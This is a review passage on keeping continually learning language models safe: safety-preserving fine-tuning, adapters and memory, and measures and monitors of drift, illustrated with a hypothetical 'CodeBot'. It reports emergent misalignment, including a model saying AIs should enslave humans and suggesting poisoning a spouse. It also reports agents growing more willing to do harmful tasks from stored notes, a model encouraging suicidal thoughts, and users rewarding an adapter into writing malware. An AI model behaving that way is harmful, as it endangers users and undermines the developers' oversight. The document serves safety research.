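Most of the safety improvement came from the projection. The version that lets some of the gradient through brought the safety score to 82.4 on its own. The KL penalty added 1.3 points, and monitoring with retraining added another 1.5. When the researchers did not recompute the directions after each subject, the full method scored only 80.1, which fits Springer and colleagues' warning. When they appended attack strings to harmful prompts, the SafeAnchor model still refused 78% of them, compared with 55% for the next best method.

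SafeAnchor's score still fell by about two points per subject, from 91.4 to 89.8, 87.1 and 85.2, and then to 81.6 after two further subjects (finance and science). This may be partly because its KL penalty uses the model from the end of the previous subject as its reference, so the anchor moves with each subject. The projection also doesn't strictly guarantee that updates avoid the protected directions, because the researchers trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that rescales each weight's update separately and can turn an update partly back towards those directions. The 500 examples determine which directions count as safety, so a disposition that none of them exercises gets no deliberate protection.

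### Choosing what the model learns from

Bach and colleagues limit the training data instead. They first drop examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch, then keep the 20% of the batch whose gradient norms are closest to the median. The method needs no safety examples, but training takes about one and a half times as long.

They measure alignment drift by how much room a model has before its safety collapses. Earlier research had found that aligned models sit in a "safety basin", a region of weight space where small random changes barely affect refusals. Beyond its edge, safety fails abruptly. The VISAGE score estimates the size of this basin. To compute it, the researchers shift the weights by various amounts in 100 random directions, measure the attack success rate S (in per cent) at each point, and average 100 − S over the points where S is below 100. Drift is the vetted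 checkpoint's score minus the current model's score. This measure can detect drift while the model still refuses everything, so it gives earlier warning than the refusal rate. However, training does not move the weights in random directions like those used to compute the score.

One test compared models trained on 3,000 examples chosen in three ways from the same harmless dataset. The Qwen model's VISAGE score fell from 78.5 to 48.8 with high-gradient examples, 57.0 with random ones and 65.5 with moderate ones. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests while learning four tasks in succession, averaged over the four stages.

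| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty towards the aligned model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The rates varied a lot between stages, so the small differences between O-LoRA and moderate gradients are weak evidence that either method is better. The KL penalty had little effect here, whereas Kaczér and colleagues greatly reduced emergent misalignment with one. This suggests that a penalty that works for one kind of data and at one strength may do little with other data or at another strength.

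The high-gradient examples were mostly classification and other short-answer tasks, with answers of about 12 tokens. The aligned model prefers long answers, so these examples produce large gradients. A large gradient means the model's prediction was far from the target, which will often be true of the corrections a deployed model can learn the most from. Filtering out high-gradient examples could therefore make CodeBot slow to unlearn its worst mistakes.

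Guo and colleagues' results suggest that choosing harmless data is not enough by itself to keep a model safe. They tested a different filter, which ranks examples by how much their gradients conflict with safety, and trained models on the 100 examples with the least conflict. In most cases this did less damage than training on random examples, but the models still complied with 53% to 71% of harmful requests. Confining the changes to an adapter helped more at first. After training on 100 random examples, the standard Llama model complied with 2.4% of harmful requests with an adapter, compared with 75.4% when all its weights could change. After 5,000 examples, the adapter version complied with 44.8%. The damage was easy to repair. Ten safety examples restored full refusals after the shorter training, and 50 did so after the longer training. This supports SafeAnchor's use of brief retraining,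 at least for restoring refusals.

### Regions proved safe

Unlike the methods above, the one in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) provides a proof about the updated model. Before any update, the developer computes a region of weight space around the current model and proves that every model in it has a stated property, such as at least 90% accuracy on an earlier task. Training can then use any data and any algorithm. If an update moves the weights outside the region, the developer projects them back to the nearest point inside.

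In the simplest version, the region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. Suppose CodeBot may comply with the borderline request at most 15% of the time. In the two-weight example, a box that lets w₁ rise to 0.03 and w₂ to 1.6 is safe, because compliance is just under 15% even at the corner where it is highest. If an update would set w₁ to 0.1 and w₂ to 0.5, projection cuts w₁ to 0.03 and leaves w₂ alone. For a neural network, the researchers carry the limits through the layers one by one to get a range that must contain the output of every model in the box. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

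The guarantee holds after any number of updates, even if the data is malicious. If the developer later adds a second property, the model has to stay where the two regions overlap, which leaves less room for learning.

The proof covers average performance on a specified kind of input, estimated from a finite test set. With 1,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the measured accuracy has to exceed the required accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. A model certified to refuse 99% of a certain kind of harmful request could still comply with the same 1% every time, and the certificate would not cover other kinds of requests. This method can certify a goal only if the goal is first expressed as a score on test inputs.

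The other main limit is scale, because the calculated ranges become looser with each layer, and in a deep network the early layers may get almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a small image classifier in full, but for larger models they certified only small classifiers that used the frozen model's output, for example to detect hate speech. The search for the largest region also tended to widen the limits on weights that hardly affected the output, so the largest region was not the most useful one. When they used some data from the next task to decide which weights should get room, average accuracy on that task rose from 20% to 73%, though it varied widely between runs. Developers of online learners usually can't do this, because they rarely know in advance what users will teach the model.

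## Learning in adapters, separate modules or memory while the core stays frozen

A developer can also leave the vetted weights unchanged and store what the model learns in a small set of added weights, a separate module, a few slots of a built-in memory, or written notes. The vetted checkpoint then stays intact through every update, but the model in use may still behave differently from it because the added part also influences the answers.

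### Low-rank adapters

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Each matrix W turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. The most popular kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices. In the notation of *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, the layer now uses

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed multiplier and training changes only A and B. If x has d_in numbers and Wx has d_out, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The number r is the adapter's rank. The adapter has r · (d_in + d_out) weights, while W has d_in · d_out.

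For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the weight matrix W has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter has 131,072 (0.8% as many), and a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 (0.05%).

At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the adapter adds γ(a · x)b to the layer's output. It measures one feature of the input and shifts the output along one fixed direction, in proportion to that feature. In CodeBot, a might respond to signs that a user is objecting to a refusal, and b might shift the output towards complying. The rank limits how many such directions the adapter has, but not how large the shift can be. Even a rank-1 product can change all 16.8 million entries of W′.

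Thinking Machines compared low-rank adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. When the models learned from example answers, the adapters kept pace until they ran out of capacity, then learned more slowly. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines suggests this is because each attempt teaches the model only about one bit, which is whether the answer was right. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights. Users' feedback is often just as simple, such as accepting or rejecting a suggestion, so a low rank is unlikely to stop CodeBot from learning that its users dislike refusals.

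One server can hold many adapters in memory and apply a different one to each request, so every user could have their own. At two bytes per weight, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B takes about 6 megabytes, whereas a separate copy of the model would take 16 gigabytes. With separate adapters, one user's feedback cannot affect anyone else's CodeBot, and deleting an adapter erases everything the model learned from that user. But a user who wants malware supplies all the feedback for their own adapter, so they can keep rewarding compliance until CodeBot writes it, without having to outweigh thousands of other users.

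### Modules, memory slots and notes

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways for a model to keep learning. One of them, Cartridges, trains a small separate component for each new body of material and attaches it to the frozen model.

The paper also mentions sparse memory fine-tuning (Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trains only a few slots of a memory layer. Such a layer contains a large table of slots, each with a key and a value. For each piece of text, it finds the few keys that match best and combines their values. Suppose CodeBot's table has a million slots and learning about a new software library changes 500 of them. If everything else is frozen, any answer that doesn't use those 500 slots stays the same. The protection depends on which slots change. If CodeBot used the same few slots whenever it decided whether to refuse, a small edit to them could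 affect every refusal.

Text memory leaves the model's weights unchanged. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) writes a note after a task about what worked, then retrieves and reads the relevant notes before a later task. Other methods revise the model's standing instructions. GEPA edits the prompt in response to feedback, and ACE keeps a "playbook" of short entries. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) combines GEPA with slow weight updates and prints some of the resulting prompts. GEPA almost never rewrote the original instructions but kept adding to them, until they read like a checklist of things to avoid, based on the model's own mistakes.

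| Where the learning goes | How much it can learn | Can people inspect it? | Can people remove it cleanly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter | A lot; more at higher rank | Mostly by testing the model | Yes, but only everything at once |
| One adapter per user | The same, from one user's data | Mostly by testing each copy | Yes, one user at a time |
| Separate module | Little new skill with Cartridges | Mostly by testing the model | Yes, one module at a time |
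| Memory slots | Depends on the number of slots | They can see which slots changed, but not easily what the change means | Yes, unless later lessons use the same slots |
| Text | What the model can put into words, retrieve and read | Yes, by reading it | Yes, one note at a time, unless notes have merged |

In every row, removal becomes harder once later learning has built on the material.

### What freezing guarantees

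Freezing the core lets the developer recover the original model. Setting B to zero gives W′ = W, and leaving out the notes restores the agent's original prompt, however long the model has been learning. The developer only has to keep a copy of the frozen weights, because adding an adapter into W and later subtracting it can leave rounding errors.

It doesn't follow that the model's behaviour stays near the original while the adapter is switched on. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, give the best argument that it might. They trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning for a short time and found that the KL divergence from the original was smaller at lower ranks. They also derived an upper bound on the divergence for a network with a single layer. The bound increases with

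c · t · (1 + c)^t · (2√r + √d_out + √d_in)²,

where t is the number of training steps and c depends on the learning rate, the size of the gradients and the width of the layer. Going from rank 1 to rank 64 in the 4,096-wide layer raises the last factor by only 23%. The number of steps matters far more. If c is 0.01, the part that depends on t is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 210,000 after 1,000.

Rottman and colleagues present the bound as a heuristic that loses its meaning once the model has drifted far. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* likewise attributes the success of adapters to small updates that stay close to the pretrained structure, but reports that drift increases with continued training. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) found that image classifiers with fewer trained layers had smaller updates and forgot less.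 Freezing most of a model therefore probably slows its drift, but none of these results sets a limit on drift for a model that keeps learning indefinitely.

### Emergent misalignment with a frozen core

Research on emergent misalignment is a good test, because much of it used adapters. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident at the nonprofit Truthful AI. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, such as "Write a function that copies a file", each answered with code that had a security flaw. Nothing in the data marked the code as flawed.

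The fine-tuned GPT-4o then gave clearly misaligned answers to 20% of a selection of questions unrelated to code, and to 5.9% of a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. One fine-tuned model said that AIs should enslave humans. When a researcher wrote that she was fed up with her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. GPT-3.5 Turbo was affected less, and GPT-4o mini was affected only when the researchers asked it for code.

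*Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of follow-up questions from the original project, states that all the open models in the experiment were trained with LoRA. These models therefore became broadly misaligned while their original weights stayed the same. The team did not know which method OpenAI's fine-tuning service used for GPT-4o, but was certain that it also trained only a small number of parameters.

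Turner and colleagues at Imperial College London soon found training data with a stronger effect. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports, their models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. The misalignment still appeared when they used only a single rank-1 adapter.

*An Emergent Mirage* reproduced the rank-1 result in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. A rank-1 adapter on one matrix of that model has fewer than 20,000 weights, or less than one for every 700,000 frozen ones. But under the usual formula, γ = α/r with α set by the developer, the multiplier was 256, compared with 2 for the rank-32 adapters in the same study. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reports the effect in a 32-billion-parameter coding model with an adapter on just one layer.

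A refusal test might not have caught any of this. Betley's model refused to give a recipe for napalm. *An Emergent Mirage* found no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, although its models gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

#### Whether the change is sudden

Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition during rank-1 training, in which the adapter learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of steps. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a speculative theoretical paper, cites later work by Arnold and Lörch in which behaviour changed well after the gradient norm peaked. If that pattern were reliable, the developer of an online learner could monitor the gradient norm and pause updates when it spiked.

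*An Emergent Mirage* looked for the transition but couldn't reproduce it. For each training step, the researchers compared the adapter's weights five steps earlier and five steps later to see whether their path had turned. They found one sharp turn, around step 200 of the first training phase, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and didn't recur in later phases.

A change in behaviour might give earlier warning. The conference paper *Emergent Misalignment* tested every checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it learned from flawed medical data. The model began to make things up early in training, before other misaligned traits appeared. This result comes from one model and one subject, so CodeBot's developer couldn't yet count on this warning.

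#### Rank and choice of model

Low rank might even contribute to broad misalignment. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* suggests that changing the model's whole personality may be easier for a tightly constrained adapter than learning one specific bad skill. Soligo and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule, looking for a run that learned the narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment, and found no strong example.

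But Gulati and Raval, in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found that misalignment in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model increased steadily with rank. At rank 128, their misalignment score was 41 on text and 71 on tests that included images. The findings are compatible, since rank 1 can be enough to cause misalignment even if a higher rank allows more. Neither finding identifies a rank that is known to be safe.

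The choice of model made a large difference in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which trained rank-32 adapters for eight open models on 13 datasets. It measures each shift as

Δ = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate),

so 0 means no increase in misaligned behaviour and 1 means the worst possible result. The average over eight kinds of behaviour ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, which had also lost some ability, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models were the least affected. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, averaged only 0.079, but its shift towards deception was 0.425.

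The placement of the adapters may explain Qwen3.8-27B's result. The adapters could change the attention matrices, which carry information between words, in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different mechanism that the adapters did not modify. If this explanation is right, which parts are frozen matters more than how many weights are trained. The explanation remains a guess, because each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. A developer can also combine an adapter with a KL penalty, as Kaczér and colleagues did when they greatly reduced emergent misalignment.

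### Agents that become less safe without any training

With text memory, the weights stay the same as in the vetted checkpoint, but the notes the model retrieves can still change its answers. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models from 2024 and 2025. The agents carried out harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and stored notes about them. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks. With the notes, all seven models carried out a larger share of the harmful tasks in all three sets of tests.

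Prompt length alone can change a model's behaviour, so the researchers also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful browser tasks that the agents carried out.

| Model | Without notes | With notes from harmless tasks | With extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
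| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore caused most of the change. For GPT-4o, the rise from 37% to 51% implies an average KL divergence of at least 0.04 nats on these tasks, which a measure of weight distance would not detect.

Zhao and colleagues reviewed the cases where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Notes about harmless tasks describe how to complete a task but rarely when to stop. In the browser tests, 50% of GPT-4o's cases came from generic procedures, 45% from actions that are harmless in most settings but dangerous in some, such as lighting a flame, and 5% from notes that only helped the agent format its output correctly. In the household tests, formatting accounted for 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the model. Some of the increase in unsafe responses there therefore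 reflects agents that had become more competent rather than more willing to do harm.

Retrieving more notes at a time made GPT-4o less safe, even though each note was harmless. Safety fell early and did not recover, and it kept falling in runs of more than 800 steps. When the agents also stored notes about refusing harmful tasks, safety declined much less, but they refused more ordinary tasks and completed fewer of them.

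### Text or weights

Storing what a model learns as text lets people read it, correct mistaken notes and delete dangerous ones without retraining. If CodeBot wrote down that users who object to refusals are usually legitimate, a reviewer could find the sentence and delete it. The same lesson would be harder to find and remove in an adapter, where it would be spread over thousands of numbers.

Zhao and colleagues' results weaken this case, because a reviewer who read the notes one by one would probably have approved them all. Someone also has to test how the notes change behaviour together. The notes also need maintenance. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) points out that ACE merges similar entries but doesn't actively delete old ones, so a bad lesson could stay in the playbook indefinitely or be merged with a good one.

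*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested how well models learn through text and through weight updates, mostly using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. With text, the models learned quickly but retained little. Accuracy on finance questions rose by almost 40% during training with GEPA, which rewrites the model's prompt, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when training moved on to biology. On questions about facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia, GEPA scored highest of all the methods, at 0.24 out of 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. A frozen model can therefore also forget, in the sense that new instructions displace old ones, although its developer can restore the old prompt.

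Weight updates also had failures. Self-distillation, which trains the model to stay close to its previous version while it learns, was the only method that finished all three subjects at or above its starting level, but its score on unchanged Wikipedia facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Cartridges preserved old facts well but learned little. For agents that used a browser, a playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on chains of three tasks from 32% to 47%, and training on a stronger agent's work raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success from zero to 40%.

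The main objection to relying on text is that difficult, open-ended learning may not fit into it. A prompt of 10,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most about 170,000 bits, and ordinary prose carries far less. The mathematics run at Thinking Machines supplied up to 320,000 bits of feedback. A store of notes can be much larger than one prompt, but only the notes the model retrieves affect its answer. Some skills are also hard to put into words, such as a sense of which approach to a proof is worth trying. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further, arguing that open-ended learning is impossible without weight updates.

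A developer could let CodeBot learn new libraries through an adapter, but require any change to what it refuses to be a written rule that a person approves. The adapter could still change the refusals as a side effect, much as fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code changed what it said about humans. The developer would therefore have to test the refusals after every adapter update, even if nobody had changed the written rules.

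## Measuring how far an updated model has moved

A refusal test after every update covers one behaviour that the developer already worries about. To enforce a KL budget or notice unexpected changes, the developer also needs a broader measure of how far the model has moved from the vetted checkpoint. Several such measures exist, but they can give conflicting results, and researchers have mostly tested how well they track lost skills rather than changed goals.

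### Estimating KL from samples

The definition of KL divergence sums over every possible response, and a language model has infinitely many. Developers therefore draw M responses y₁, …, y_M from the updated model and calculate

estimate = (1/M) · Σᵢ ln [ π_new(yᵢ | x) / π_ref(yᵢ | x) ].

As Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, this estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can even be negative, which the true divergence never is. For the borderline request on which CodeBot's compliance rose from 10% to 30%, each sampled refusal contributes −0.25 to the average and each compliance 1.10, and the true value is 0.154 nats. With ten samples, the estimate is negative about 15% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 nats takes about 3,800 sampled responses to this one request.

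John Schulman's popular correction adds π_ref/π_new − 1 to each term. The added amount averages to zero and keeps every term from being negative. In the CodeBot example, the correction cuts the standard error by about 70%. But the added amount becomes very large when a sampled response was far more likely under the reference than under the updated model. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write positive film reviews and measured its divergence from the original on 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, the plain estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats around an average of 6.76. Schulman's version had a standard deviation of 2.54 because the trained model still occasionally wrote the negative reviews that the original favoured.

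Amini and colleagues propose comparing the two models' full next-token probabilities at every position in each sampled response and adding up the exact divergences. This estimate is never negative and never noisier than the plain one (0.11 nats in the same test), and it takes about as long to compute. It also helps with rare behaviour. Suppose the updated CodeBot starts writing a backdoor in 1% of its responses, up from one in a million. A hundred sampled responses will include no backdoor 37% of the time, and the plain estimate will then be slightly below zero. The next-token calculation includes the 1% probability whenever a response reaches the point where the backdoor could begin, even if it doesn't begin there.

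### Choices that change the number

Samples from the updated model give its divergence from the reference. Samples from the vetted checkpoint give the divergence in the opposite direction, which better shows lost behaviours, such as CodeBot's security warnings. A developer can also reuse conversations from an older version by weighting each response by π_new/π_old, but this becomes unreliable for long responses. If the new version gives each token 1.01 times the probability the old one did, a 500-token response gets a weight of about 145.

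The choice of unit also affects the measurement, as it did for the silent teacher. If an update adds 2 nats at the point where CodeBot either helps or refuses, and nothing afterwards, the average per token is 0.1 nats for a 20-token reply and 0.001 for a 2,000-token reply. A model that learns to write longer answers can therefore seem to drift less. Some studies compare only the first token after the prompt. This takes little compute and works for multiple-choice questions, but it would miss a backdoor halfway through a program.

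The choice of prompts probably affects the measurement most. Prompts from the task the model is learning will usually show more change than unrelated prompts, but only unrelated prompts can show side effects. An average over either kind can hide a complete change on a few prompts. A limit of, say, 1 nat means little unless the developer also states which prompts are used, which model generates the samples, and whether the limit applies to each token or to a whole response.

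### Does KL predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets about other tasks. This would be very useful, since nobody can list all the tasks a general-purpose model could already do.

Shenfeld and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from a small image network. It first learned to tell odd digits from even ones and to classify pictures of clothing, and then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so very different policies could all score perfectly. They trained the network in several ways, with many learning rates, and recorded how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For each measure of change, they then fitted a quadratic curve to these accuracy losses. R² is the share of the variation in the losses that the curve explains.

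| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, reference relative to updated model | 0.96 |
| KL, updated model relative to reference | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Weight distance, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Activation change (Euclidean distance) | 0.55 |
| Weight distance, unweighted sum of changes | 0.34 |

Large changes in the weights sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. Weighting the changes as elastic weight consolidation does still left over 40% of the variation in forgetting unexplained.

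Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would move the network least, as measured by KL. Training on those labels caused the least forgetting, which suggests that the link between KL and forgetting is not a coincidence. The link was weaker in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where R² was 0.71. They attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker relationship. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, then tested them on the other tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two sets of safety questions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation between KL and the average drop in scores was 0.52. Squaring this gives an R² of 0.27, compared with the earlier figures of 0.96 and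 0.71.

| New task | Training method | KL | Drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge | A larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| General knowledge | Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic game | Its own correct answers | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Arithmetic game | A larger model's answers | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Arithmetic game | Reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 0.9 |

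Reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game produced more than ten times the divergence of training on the model's own general-knowledge answers, yet the model forgot far less. Pooling such different tasks lowers the correlation between divergence and forgetting. The image network had one new task, one old task and only ten possible outputs, so the researchers could measure its KL divergence precisely over hundreds of runs. Chen and colleagues combined several models and tasks, had far fewer runs, and estimated each divergence from 100 examples. They reported a straight-line correlation, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve.

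These differences don't explain everything. Chen and colleagues list divergences for two models. In both, reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and caused the least forgetting on every task. But in four of the six comparisons between the other two methods, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting. KL seems to separate mild updates from severe ones but to rank the severe ones poorly.

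Both teams found that models trained with reinforcement learning forget less because they learn from their own current responses, which keeps them near their starting point. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models learning to follow instructions. These findings suggest that a deployed model that learns from ratings of its own replies should forget fewer of its skills, but they give less assurance about its refusals. The vetted CodeBot already complies with the borderline request 10% of the time, so a policy that always complies is only 2.3 nats away.

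Forgetting is also an imperfect measure of goal change. The CodeBot that writes whatever users accept at a glance could score as well as before on tests of knowledge, and a model that forgot some chemistry would score worse even if its goal stayed the same. Chen and colleagues included safety questions, but they averaged the drop over all the other tests, so it doesn't isolate a change in safety. A goal change may also appear mainly outside the new task, as when training on insecure code changed what models said about humans. KL on coding prompts may not reflect the size of such a change.

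### Following an adapter from checkpoint to checkpoint

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, tested every checkpoint on the same reference set rather than on prompts from each new task. They never trained on this set. They taught three models of about 1 billion parameters to classify central bank statements, then to answer science questions, then to solve arithmetic problems. Each model learned all three tasks through a single rank-8 adapter, with 500 training examples per task. After each task, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of the original, which they obtained by switching the adapter off. A developer who uses adapters can do the same without loading a second model.

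| Model | KL from the original after each task (nats) | Average accuracy on the three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.0, 3.7, 8.0 | 52%, 44%, 32% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.5, 0.4, 3.3 | 52%, 61%, 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.5, 0.7, 3.8 | 54%, 58%, 49% |

Training on arithmetic caused the largest jump in divergence in all three models, whether it came first or last. It also made them worse at arithmetic than they had been just before that training. A developer monitoring divergence would have had good reason to investigate.

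A fixed limit on divergence would have worked less well. After the first task, Gemma had diverged about six times as far as Qwen or Llama, but its average accuracy was about the same. Qwen's divergence later grew almost ninefold, while its accuracy fell by two percentage points. Over all 18 checkpoints from both task orders, the correlation between divergence and accuracy was −0.68. It was −0.85 in the original order but only −0.29 in the reversed order, which could easily be chance with nine checkpoints. Paula and colleagues conclude that KL is useful for describing drift but that nobody should yet use it to set thresholds for intervening.

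### Reading the activations

A developer who can inspect a model's internals can measure its movement towards a particular trait. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which do this for character traits. A persona vector is a direction in activation space, calculated as the difference between the model's average activations for responses that show the trait and for responses that do not.

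Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built an alarm from seven such directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait t, they gave the original model instructions that embodied the trait and instructions that contradicted it, and computed a direction d_t of length one. At each later checkpoint k, they ran 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations into a vector h_k. The movement along each trait is

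Δs_t = (h_k − h_0) · d_t,

where h_0 is the same average for the original model. A statistical model then predicted from the seven movements how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers, and the alarm went off if the prediction exceeded 6%.

The alarm was calibrated on four datasets and tested on three others, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It missed about four of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged about five of 251 safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous training runs, it went off before the model's answers crossed the threshold, or at the same time. The check doesn't require the model to write any answers, so a developer could run it often and run full tests only when the alarm goes off.

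The total distance moved was not enough to show how misaligned a model had become. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main direction of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The full profile of seven traits distinguished them. Nghiem and colleagues warn that the alarm may need recalibrating for a new architecture, update method or starting state, or for longer training. Continual learning changes both the starting state and the length of training, because each update starts from the previous one and adds more training.

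The directions may also go out of date. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors keep changing during a model's initial training before they stabilise. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that the same trait has a different direction when a prompt gives the model a different persona. Measurements that use the vetted checkpoint's directions, and any alarm based on them, may therefore become less accurate the further a model moves from its usual character.

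Activations can also change while the weights stay the same. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model talked with a simulated user in distress and drifted from its normal assistant character until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting its activations along one direction reduced the problem. A developer should therefore compare old and new versions at the same point in a conversation, and include long conversations.

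### Fixed tests and direct comparisons

A fixed set of test questions measures behaviour directly, but a change in the score may be noise. Kaplan therefore starts by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. Kaplan then fine-tunes models on data with known proportions of harmful advice to find the smallest change the test can detect. With 30 questions per disposition, each in six wordings, the test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from variability in the tested model, so asking more questions helped more than using a better AI judge.

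An overall score can still miss a shift. In a preliminary run with seven dispositions, the combined score stayed the same even though self-interest and acceptance of oversight had clearly changed. Kaplan also took Nghiem and colleagues' internal readings on the same models. In the model whose step-by-step reasoning kept the drift out of its answers, these readings rose steadily as the share of harmful advice increased, long before the answers changed at 90%.

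Fixed tests only cover dispositions that somebody thought of. To find other changes, a developer could run the old and new models on a large collection of real prompts, rank the prompts by how much the models diverge, and have people read the answers at the top of the list. Many of the differences would be harmless, such as those caused by learning a new library, but reviewers could find changes that nobody had thought to test for. The developer could also compare the models' internals. Kaplan cites preliminary evidence from Fierro and Roger that emergent misalignment can be detected in the changed weights. Kaplan also cites Galichin and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses its existing features rather than creating new ones. If so, a search for new features would miss most of the change.

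For agents that learn through text, we can compare two versions of a file. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, scored edits to the skill files that tell an agent how to do its work. They converted each version into a vector with a text-embedding model and fitted a direction in the vector space that represents seeking sensitive data. On 68 edits, this method correctly identified whether the edit increased or decreased data-seeking 91% of the time. Keyword rules were correct 63% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was correct 100% of the time when asked directly. Leshin and colleagues still consider their method useful where speed and identical scores on every run matter. But they wrote the edits to change data-seeking clearly, so the test was easier than detecting the combined effect of many individually harmless notes.

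### Forecasting where a model is heading

All these measures describe a model at one moment. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should instead study trajectories, which are how a model's capabilities and propensities change as it learns. Before release, evaluators would put copies of the model through long sequences of simulated use, some ordinary and some adversarial. They would pause learning at intervals to test each copy. The results would show which behaviours the model can develop and how often it develops them. Evaluators would also use the results to train a monitor that forecasts the model's later behaviour from its current state and next interactions.

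They see two possible obstacles. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If a difference in state starts at size δ and grows at rate λ per update, after t updates it is about

δ · exp(λt).

Suppose the differences between two copies of CodeBot double with every update. A difference of one millionth then grows to about 1 after 20 updates. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten updates, or about two days at one update every five hours.

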